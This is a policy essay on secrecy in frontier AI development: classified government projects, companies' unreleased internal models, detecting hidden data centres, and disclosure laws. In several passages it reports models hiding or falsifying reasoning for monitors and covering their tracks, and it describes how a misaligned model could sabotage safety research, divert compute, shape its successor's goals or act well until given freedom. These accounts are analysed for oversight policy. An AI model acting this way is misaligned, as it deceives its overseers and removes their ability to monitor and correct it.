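Companies can already see from public models that the race is close, so hiding their internal models will not restore the ignorance that made the race safer in the 2013 model. Disclosure would matter most if a company's private lead were much larger than its public one. Disclosing that lead might persuade less hostile rivals that cutting corners was pointless, but it could also push a hostile government to take greater risks.

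It is also uncertain how decisive the race is. Small leads do not seem to have been decisive so far, since the three companies have stayed close. Recursive self-improvement could change this if a company a few weeks ahead could use its AI to extend its lead faster than others could catch up. In that case, Emery-Xu and colleagues would favour keeping capabilities private, while Fudenberg and Koh would want companies to reveal internal progress so that they could keep to an agreed pace. Developers could partly address both concerns by letting an independent body check their internal models and tell rivals only whether each company was keeping to the agreement.

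## Secret programmes run by governments

An independent body can check internal models only if it knows where they are. A government that built AGI in a classified programme could hide the work from that body, the public and most elected officials. Secrecy and centralisation are separate choices, since a government could merge the leading companies publicly or run a small secret project alongside them. The best-known American proposal combines one large project with tight security.

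### How a classified project would work

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the United States might set up such a project, without taking a side on whether it should. The president could start with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If the government claimed most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if every AI company remained private. A literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but people disagree about whether it would work in practice without the approval of Congress or the courts.

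The researchers would need security clearances and would work in guarded buildings designed to prevent eavesdropping. The American government also divides its most sensitive secrets into compartments, open only to people with both a clearance and a need to know. An engineer might know how to run the chips but not how the model scored on a hacking test. For the most closely held Pentagon programmes, the defence secretary can waive the usual reports to Congress and brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees. Under such rules, a few hundred researchers might know the model well, a handful of legislators might know that it existed, and chip suppliers would know only that the government had placed an urgent order.

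Compartments create a safety problem, because technical staff will be the first to see a dangerous ability, and the people who could stop the project may never hear about it. Hastings-Woodhouse would require staff to report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and whenever the project increased by a set factor its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). In 2025, the factor in companies' rules ranged from two at OpenAI to six at Google DeepMind. A project whose effective compute grew a hundredfold would report six times with a factor of two and twice with a factor of six.

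Urgent warnings could travel through something like CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse a training run, and a channel through which dissenters can stay anonymous while a representative argues their case. These measures would improve on an ordinary classified programme. But a government in a hurry would have to give the board the power to delay it, and outsiders could not tell whether the board was using that power.

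### The case for a state project

The fullest argument for such a project is "IV. The Project", an essay in the series *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, probably as a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers. He expected the core research team to move to a secure site.

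His first reason is theft. He thinks no private company can withstand an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence, and that only the state can supply the necessary vetting, monitoring and physical protection. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* mentions the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from Google. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Gladstone learned of one attack in which the attackers stole intellectual property from a big company's AI data centre, and of another that could have shut down a similar centre for months. Neither company is named, so outsiders cannot check these accounts.

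Still, the threat is credible. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state hacking organisations with more than 1,000 staff, who can spend years on one operation and recruit insiders. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on model weights, said that a national project would need SL5 protection against a rival like China. This is a good reason for the government to help guard the weights, but a weaker reason to have only one project, because the government could protect several companies.

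The second reason is to end the race between companies. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to use part of its lead to work on safety, which is difficult if a close competitor will not wait. Suppose, in the 2013 race model from the previous section, that full precautions take 12 months, the nearest American rival is two months behind, and enmity between the companies is 0.5. The leader chooses safety of (2/12)/0.5, or 0.33, which leaves a 67% chance of disaster. If the American companies merge, their nearest rival might be a Chinese project eight months behind. Even with enmity of 1, the merged project would choose safety of 0.67, and the chance of disaster would fall to 33%.

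Aschenbrenner's third reason is that elected governments, not chief executives, should command what may become the world's most powerful weapon. He writes that courts, constitutions and the habit of refusing illegal orders have long restrained the American military, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. But courts and legislatures can restrain only what they know about. He recognises this in a footnote, where he says that the project should not repeat the Manhattan Project's secrecy towards Congress and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. With that condition, his argument supports state control but not a secret programme as the term is used here.

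In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved. Congress would fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give items they needed a "DX" rating, requiring suppliers to fill those orders before any others. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a national project could bring forward the growth in computing power for training by two years.

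The recommendation does not mention secrecy or safety. Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that the project can slow down without falling behind, whereas the commission's wording makes racing the purpose.

### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares a single Western project with several. Forethought describes it as a rough note with tentative conclusions.

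| Factor | Why one project might be better | Why it might not be | Forethought's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | It would have no Western competitor | Teams inside it could still compete; regulation could restrain several companies, which also compete to look safe | Probably less racing, but perhaps not much less |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead | China might centralise too, and bureaucracy might slow the Americans | Unclear |
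| Concentration of power | Designers could build in checks and sell wide access | No competitor could expose abuses, and the project would be closer to the president | More concentrated, by an uncertain amount |
| Security against theft | The government could protect a single target well | A bigger prize would attract stronger and earlier attacks | Unclear |

China's response could reverse the result of the race example. If Beijing sped up in response to the merger and the American lead shrank from eight months to two, the merged project would choose a safety level of only 0.17. The chance of disaster would then be 83%, higher than before the merger. With these numbers, merging helps only if the lead over China stays above four months. Nobody knows whether it would, and sponsors who describe the project as a race give China a strong reason to hurry.

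Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is probably bad overall, because it would concentrate so much power. A small group could train the only advanced system to secretly obey them, and there would be few independent experts to discover this. The project's founders could promise checks and balances, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough. Several competing companies would limit one another even if such promises were broken.

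The case for centralising AI development depends largely on whether dictatorship or catastrophe from misaligned AI seems more likely. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for a long pause, provided that centralisation actually led to one. Secrecy makes that trade-off worse, because openness about capabilities and risks is one of the checks Forethought would want on a single project.

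Governments could control part of AI development and leave the rest to companies. A central project could train and test the most advanced models, then share slightly weaker ones with companies that compete to sell them. Governments have also protected many military secrets without taking over the industries behind them. For example, they classify the design of a stealth bomber but let anyone buy steel and electricity. The same approach would work for advanced AI if the dangerous part is a special military application, but not if the general model is itself the weapon.

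### Sabotage and public trust

Rival states may also try to disable a state project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine the United States sending its best researchers and chips to a desert compound to build superintelligence. China would see the compound by satellite. If the Americans succeeded, they could dominate China, and if they lost control of their AI, it could destroy China too. China would be in danger either way, so it would try to disable the project before either could happen.

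Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start by spying and then quietly corrupt training runs. If that failed, it might openly attack cooling and power systems, or bomb the data centre. Burying the computers would give limited protection, because spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would also make construction take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

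Hendrycks and colleagues identify a serious flaw in plans for a quick victory, but they make sabotage look more reliable than it is. One precedent they give is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium afterwards. An attack on American soil could also start a war, which might deter China from trying. More importantly, satellite photographs of a data centre don't show how capable the model inside is. A government that has to guess might attack a harmless project or ignore a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want rivals to allow inspections, which a secret programme would rule out.

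Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that people adopt a technology when they understand its risks, and that a secret military project would make the American public suspicious of AI in general. Their example is nuclear power, which they say is still associated with the bomb even though it has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. They prefer the model of the Apollo programme, a public and civilian effort that cost about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project, roughly 0.4% a year, or $100 billion today.

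Nuclear power had other problems, including high construction costs and the accident at Three Mile Island, so it is weak evidence about secrecy. Apollo is a useful example of a government running an enormous technical project in public, where people could see its failures. But it was also a race against the Soviet Union, and openness would not remove the pressure to win.

### The Manhattan Project as evidence

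Supporters and critics of secret programmes both cite the Manhattan Project, but its history helps the critics more. The government spent about $2 billion on it while almost no one in Congress knew what the money was for. According to *The New World* (1962), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few congressional leaders in 1944 because he needed their help to get the funding through. In 1943, he had persuaded Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, to drop an inquiry into the project's plutonium plant. Truman got a full briefing only on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president.

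The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from American legislators far better than from the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on Allied work since 1941. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy. The secrecy itself also raised suspicion. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to warn him that they were probably building a bomb.

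Compartmentalisation also endangered staff. In a 1975 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge did not know what they were making and were storing it in ways that could have set off a chain reaction. The army had not wanted them to know. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, sent Feynman to tell the plant's managers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for safety unless the staff learned how the material behaved. The army then allowed the staff to be told, and the plant changed its procedures.

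The project handled its most famous risk better. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. The reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away, and Hans Bethe calculated that this would not happen. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the analysis in 1946, a year after the first test, and found that the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They still called further work "highly desirable" because the experimental evidence was thin.

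Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. A 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, made the figure widely known. Bethe rejected it in 1976, saying that ignition was impossible and that nobody had needed a probability. The Manhattan Project therefore probably never had a formal limit on this risk. A few scientists settled a question that affected everyone on Earth, and they were right, but nobody outside the project could have caught an error.

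Scientists who objected had little effect. The Allies had started work because they feared a German bomb, but Germany decided in 1942 not to make a full-scale effort. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and that he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and about 70 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the terms of surrender and refused them. The petition went through official channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

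The analogy between the atomic bomb and AI fails in several ways, only some of which favour openness. A thief with enough chips can run stolen model weights at once, whereas a stolen bomb design was useless without years of work on reactors and factories. On the other hand, physicists could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will do. They therefore rely more on testing and have more to lose by keeping outside testers away. AI companies also already sell their models to the public, which nobody did with the bomb in 1942, and employ thousands of people who know how to build them. A government would therefore have to make secret what is now partly common knowledge.

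### Could a project stay hidden?

Researchers who study how to enforce international AI agreements have estimated how easily inspectors could find a secret data centre. They usually measure its size in H100s, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that the signs of a data centre weaken quickly as its size decreases.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer could see | Prospects of detection |
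|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling | Very poor |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Poor |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building | Good, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | A very large cooling and power supply | Hard to conceal, but not impossible |

The 10 MW limit comes mainly from a single analysis of satellite images. Its software detected every data centre in the sample above that size and missed all four below it, but four is too few to set an exact limit. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

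Chip records also limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could have roughly that many chips at most. New chips are easier to track because a handful of companies make them and their key parts.

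A secret AI site may be hard to detect from its power use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. A secret site could therefore run without the public grid. Chips' computing per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years the same work would need only about 32 MW. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) suggests also using infrared images, which can reveal waste heat, and customs data on the movement of key components.

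A finished data centre is easier to hide than its construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. Few companies make the necessary pressure vessels, and anyone can track the ships that lay power cables. A data centre in an old mine would be easier to maintain, but the builders would have to hide a lot of digging.

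Staff can also expose a secret programme. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about secret AI-driven research, notes that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know and the importance of what they know. If each person independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 26% with 300 people (1 − 0.999^300) and about 95% with 3,000. The rate is invented, and patriotism or the threat of prison could lower it, but a foreign government needs only one well-placed spy to learn the secret.

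All these estimates concern hidden buildings, chips and people. A government could avoid much of the difficulty of hiding these by running its secret project in publicly known data centres. Observers would see the usual heat and power use, and could not tell whether the computers were serving customers or training a classified model. A government is therefore unlikely to hide the existence of a large programme from a determined rival for long, but it has a reasonable chance of hiding the programme's capabilities and safety problems from its own citizens.

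### What the United States has set up

The commission's recommendation did not bind Congress, and the official programmes announced the following year were much looser than a single AGI project. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the government was a customer of competing companies. A defence law passed that December ordered the Pentagon to form a steering committee by April 2026 to study AGI and other future AI and recommend policy.

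The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the programme whose publicity most likens it to the Manhattan Project. The order compares the two in urgency and ambition. But the Genesis Mission is public, and it aims to speed up science by connecting the Department of Energy's supercomputers and data to AI models. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 and Fable 5 even under the export control on those models. None of these measures put AGI development under a single government command. A classified programme could exist without appearing in any public document, but the most capable publicly known models still belong to companies.

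## Models that companies keep to themselves

A company can end up with a secret programme without deciding to start one or meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose it trains a new model, and its researchers start using it while other staff test it and prepare it for customers. A developer's use of a model for its own work is called internal deployment, whether or not the public ever gets access. If the researchers use the model to help build its successor, the successor may be ready before the first model has reached the public. The company may then postpone the first model's release or skip it, and outsiders fall further behind.

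The internal-external gap is the difference in time or capability between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. Some gap is normal. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing and safety work.

### Why the gap may widen

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, guesses that companies typically announce a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. How far public models fall behind internal ones in that time depends on how fast AI is improving. The table shows how many times longer the internal model's tasks would be than the public model's, assuming that the length of task a model can manage doubles at a steady rate.

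| Gap | Length doubles every four months | Length doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 23 |

METR's measurements have recently been doubling about every four months. If AI sped up research enough to halve that time, the capability gap between a company's internal and released models would grow even if the company released its models as promptly as before.

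In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) also expects the delay to get longer. Before a release, a company has to build filters against dangerous requests, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners and deal with legal questions. It also has to train the model for jobs such as designing slides, which its own researchers don't need. All this slows work on the next model. Releases could also become unpopular if each new model replaced another group of office workers, though Patel notes that the data do not yet show AI automating whole white-collar jobs. A company that improved its AI without releasing it might avoid this backlash.

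Patel also thinks a company would earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of its current models. His essay, as quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), cites a leaked letter from Situational Awareness, the investment firm that Aschenbrenner founded. According to the letter, Anthropic accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% between January and June. By the letter's estimate, over 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude, which would leave less than 30% for customers. These are an investor's figures, so they deserve some caution.

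Companies also have a more ordinary commercial motive for keeping models to themselves. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company far ahead of its competitors does best by selling access to its top model at a high price, but that a company with a narrow lead may do better to keep the model and use it to build software that competitors with older models cannot match.

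The main reason for companies to release their best models is revenue. A company that kept those models to itself would lose much of what it earns by selling access to them, which is awkward for one about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also disavowed keeping models back, saying of advanced AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." His statement is weak evidence, since OpenAI dropped its early commitment to openness. The lost revenue is a better reason to expect releases to continue, at least until a company gains more from using a model itself than from selling access to it.

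### What outsiders know about the gap in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic began using a first version internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on a second AI Futures Project blog. News of the model leaked about a month later, as thezvi recorded in *AI #162*. Anthropic then announced the model, said its hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release, and gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. By late June, four months after internal use began, the public still could not use it.

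Mythos was therefore a secret for about a month and a restricted model for much longer. Once people knew about it, they could prepare. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned large banks about the risks. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was partly marketing, or a cover for a shortage of computing power. Whatever the motive, some of the world's largest companies could use the model while their smaller competitors could not.

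Mathematical proofs are evidence of an unreleased model's abilities that outsiders can check without trusting the company or having access to the model. Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October, many with proofs that a computer can verify, and warned that some of the others could contain errors. The proofs do not show how much computing power they took, or whether the models are equally far ahead in other fields.

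The broader claims in Mills' report of 24 November rest on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. They also said that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Insiders disagreed about whether the problems could be solved.

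Axios had so many sources that a few disgruntled employees are unlikely to have misled it. But readers cannot tell which models the sources meant, or how many of the sources had worked with those models directly. Some of what they said fits the public record. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and METR measured faster progress at Anthropic once it could include unreleased models. The closest public evidence for the claim about hidden reasoning comes from the Hugging Face breach. Sam Manning of GovAI said the agents there had tried to cover their tracks and alter their reasoning transcripts (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

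An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

One proposed solution is for companies to keep their best models to themselves and sell only products built on them. Researchers warn that internal testing and use are risky too, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Big Technology also expects a company with a narrow lead to find this arrangement profitable. If a company adopted it and cited safety, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the deciding motive was safety or profit.

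Manning's colleague Alan Chan told reporters in September that models inside AI companies had not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." He thought the test results that companies publish before releasing a model may not reflect how they have used it. He also thought missing safeguards might have contributed to some of the summer's incidents, but did not say which.

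Chan spoke under his own name, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off in their hacking tests. But OpenAI had switched some of them off for the test, and it already monitored most of its internal coding work. The incidents therefore show that safeguards were missing in some of the most dangerous settings. They are weaker evidence that safeguards are missing in everyday internal use, which outsiders can hardly observe.

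### Kokotajlo's argument against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo's essay starts from the claim that a company could hide AGI for months and would want to, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. Google employees exposed two earlier secret projects at Google, a censored search engine for China and a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to need fewer people than these did, because AI would do much of the research. He also expects the company to bring in the White House, since a president who is already involved would tend to see a whistleblower as a traitor.

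So far, AI companies have not kept their secrets very well. Mythos leaked within about five weeks, and dozens of people spoke to Axios. But the public learned little from the leaks about whether the models were safe, which matters most for the rest of his argument.

Kokotajlo also argues that very few people would judge whether the AI was aligned. A few dozen staff would study it, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The scientists who worried about igniting the atmosphere in 1942 were also few, but they could calculate the answer. Kokotajlo expects AI staff to rely more on speculation and less on calculation. He points out that SpaceX's rockets still explode in tests, even though its engineers have well-understood physics and decades of measurements. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals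 a model will acquire in training.

Such a small group could easily miss a serious error. Kokotajlo separates alignment failures that make a system resist correction from those that don't. People can find and repair a fault that the system does not hide. But if a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers, a single failure that makes it resist correction could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely result of a secret project is a misaligned superhuman AI whose overseers believe it is aligned.

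In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, explained how an error of this kind could spread. Models inside a company may get access to its code, computing power and experiments. As the models take over more of the research, people check a smaller share of it. A misaligned model could use its position to weaken the safety research, divert computing power to its own ends or give the same goals to its successor, which would be more capable and so harder to catch.

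*Beware delaying public deployment* uses the same mechanism to argue that a safety check just before release comes too late, because by then the internal model that did the research may already have determined the goals of the model being tested.

Stix and colleagues recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, set rules on which staff and AI systems may use a model and for what, and share selected information with governments. They noted that rules on dangerous pathogens and research reactors apply before anyone has a product to sell. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi writes that Apollo has since called for reports to the government on how much of the research loop companies have automated.

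In the last part of his argument, Kokotajlo supposes that the technical work succeeds and the AI is aligned. The few people who control it could then use it to take over the government. They might also be tempted to use it for smaller things, such as asking it how to avoid a trial they feared over earlier reckless decisions. Someone who is optimistic about alignment can therefore still object to secrecy because of the power it gives to a few people. Apollo's report describes a similar risk, that a company could become extremely powerful through automated research with few outward signs.

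The argument is strongest for faults in the model itself, where thousands of outsiders might notice what a few dozen employees had missed. It is weaker for faults in how a company operates. No outside user of Claude could have seen that Anthropic's test environment had an open internet connection, and the warnings before the Hugging Face breach got lost inside OpenAI. The argument also depends on AI doing most of a company's research, and at Anthropic people still directed the work in 2026.

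### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would do harm by intensifying the race and helping someone careless or power-hungry to win. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out even if the company says nothing, as the Soviet Union found out about the atomic bomb.

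He had also thought of openness as a single scale, from published weights and code to total secrecy. On reflection, he saw that a company could reveal what its models can do without giving terrorists a copy. He had wanted well-meaning people to reach AGI first, but came to think that in a chaotic race even they would be tempted to abuse their power.

His claim about the race is probably too strong for 2026. The race models show that news of a close rival can do harm as long as companies have precautions left to give up, and companies still have some. His point about China is better supported, since a government that can spy on a company loses less from the company's secrecy than the public does.

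Kokotajlo wants chief executives to declare publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Companies would then make commitments, and governments would make rules, that took effect once models reached agreed scores on certain tests:

- Companies would publish the best scores of their internal models.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use.
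- Each company would publish a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use, and keep it up to date.
- Employees could criticise the safety case in public without getting approval first.

He estimates that this would apply 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety cases and the models. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn certain things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this drawback. He is not confident in his argument, and less confident in the proposals.

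The proposals differ widely in effort and risk. Publishing test scores and a safety case takes some staff time and reveals little that would help a thief. Giving 10,000 researchers access is riskier. Even if only one in 1,000 planned to misuse the model, the company would have to find 10 people, any of whom could collect the model's answers to train another model. Monitoring would help, but the companies' record in 2026 is a reason to start with a smaller group.

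### Patel's release-first rule

Patel would go further and make companies release their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve future ones. Patel would also require that the public has had the model for at least 90 days by then. Otherwise, a company could wait out the period and never release the model.

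Under Patel's rule, a company could not use a model to help build its successor until the model had been public for 90 days. The company's research could therefore never run more than about one generation ahead of what the public had, and a chain of models that each built the next could produce at most four generations a year. The released version could have extra protections. For instance, Anthropic could have used Mythos for AI research only once the public had been able to use Fable, the protected version of the same model.

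The rule has at least two gaps. First, someone has to decide what counts as a new model. Amodei's version, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), covers models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid such a threshold by improving its model in small steps. Second, the rule restricts only the building of better AI. A company could still use an unreleased model to develop products or advise its leaders, so the rule would only partly limit the concentration of power.

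Patel's main argument is that building the next AI is the most dangerous job a company can give a model. If the company's monitors can't catch the model helping a user make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents corrupting the training data or leaving weaknesses in the next model's sandbox. A company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it to the public should therefore not let it design its successor. This argument is hard to rebut when the problem is poor alignment or poor monitoring, which is what the unnamed employees described to Axios.

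Patel's argument is less convincing about misuse. Patel claims that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build another. But a perfectly obedient model might be safe with a few hundred vetted researchers and deadly in the hands of a terrorist. Release also exposes the model's safeguards to a huge number of people, some of whom will work hard to break them. If no safeguard were good enough for release, Patel's rule would ban the company from using the model for AI research. Some people would welcome that, but it is much stricter than a 90-day wait.

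*Beware delaying public deployment*, which appeared about five months before Patel's essay, concedes that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over one to five years, the effect is less clear, because public use reveals what a model can do and lets more defenders prepare. Biological weapons probably favour the attacker more than cyberattacks do, but companies can refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders. According to the post, Mythos posed little risk of a global catastrophe and Anthropic should have released it soon after training.

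Public release also helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or train their own models on its answers. The post calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Patel suggests that released models could refuse to do frontier AI research. That would stop rivals from using them as researchers, but rivals could still train their own models on answers to ordinary questions.

Foreign rivals would also be free to ignore an American rule. The best open models, which come from Chinese companies, trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a three-month wait could erase much of the American lead. The wait would set American companies back by less than three months, because their researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. Patel assumes a rule for the whole industry, and his case would be much harder to sustain if Chinese companies didn't follow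 it.

AdamYedidia found most of Patel's essay persuasive but doubted that a period of public use without incident would be strong evidence that a model was safe enough to build its successor. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of fault. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every million tasks, whatever the task. In 10 million public tasks, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99%. But if the model misbehaves only when doing AI research inside the company, public use won't reveal the fault. Patel's own safeguard has this effect, because nobody can see how a model behaves when doing frontier AI research in public if it refuses to do it there.

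A model that hides its reasoning from monitors might also behave well until it had more freedom. Public use is therefore a better test for general recklessness and cheating, which caused much of the trouble in 2026, than for deliberate sabotage. To look for sabotage, a company would need to closely supervise the model doing research before giving it wider access. Patel's rule would work better as a limit on the gap than as proof that a model is safe.

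Governments can accidentally widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use. In 2026, American officials restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and put export controls on Fable, though the controls may also have delayed some of Anthropic's internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that safety tests and legal duties that apply only before a public release can also widen the gap, because the company can keep using the model while the public waits. Its author was far from certain that such rules do more harm than good, but recommended that nobody delay a release without also slowing development and internal use.

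## Reporting laws, auditors and embedded evaluators

Lawmakers can avoid widening the gap by applying their rules to the models companies use internally as well as the ones they release. California's safety law does this in part, and the European Union's does it much less. Under either law, a disclosure is useful only if it reaches somebody who can understand it and act on it, such as a regulator, a judge or a member of the company's board, and much of the information is lost before it reaches them.

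### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow a year later. Both address catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Illinois passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. The EU's AI Act is much broader, but a Code of Practice explains how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can comply with it.

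| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers, with the same two thresholds | Companies offering very capable models in the EU, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
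| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where the public needs them; the full versions go to the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
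| Models in internal use | The framework must cover them, and the state gets regular summaries of the risks | Much the same as in California | Few duties for a model that the company never offers in the EU |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on serious risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No special protection beyond general employment law | The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the Act since August 2026 |
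| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

The operations are the individual calculations used to train a model. The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined at most $1 million (0.002% of revenue) for one violation in California, but up to $1.5 billion (3%) in the EU.

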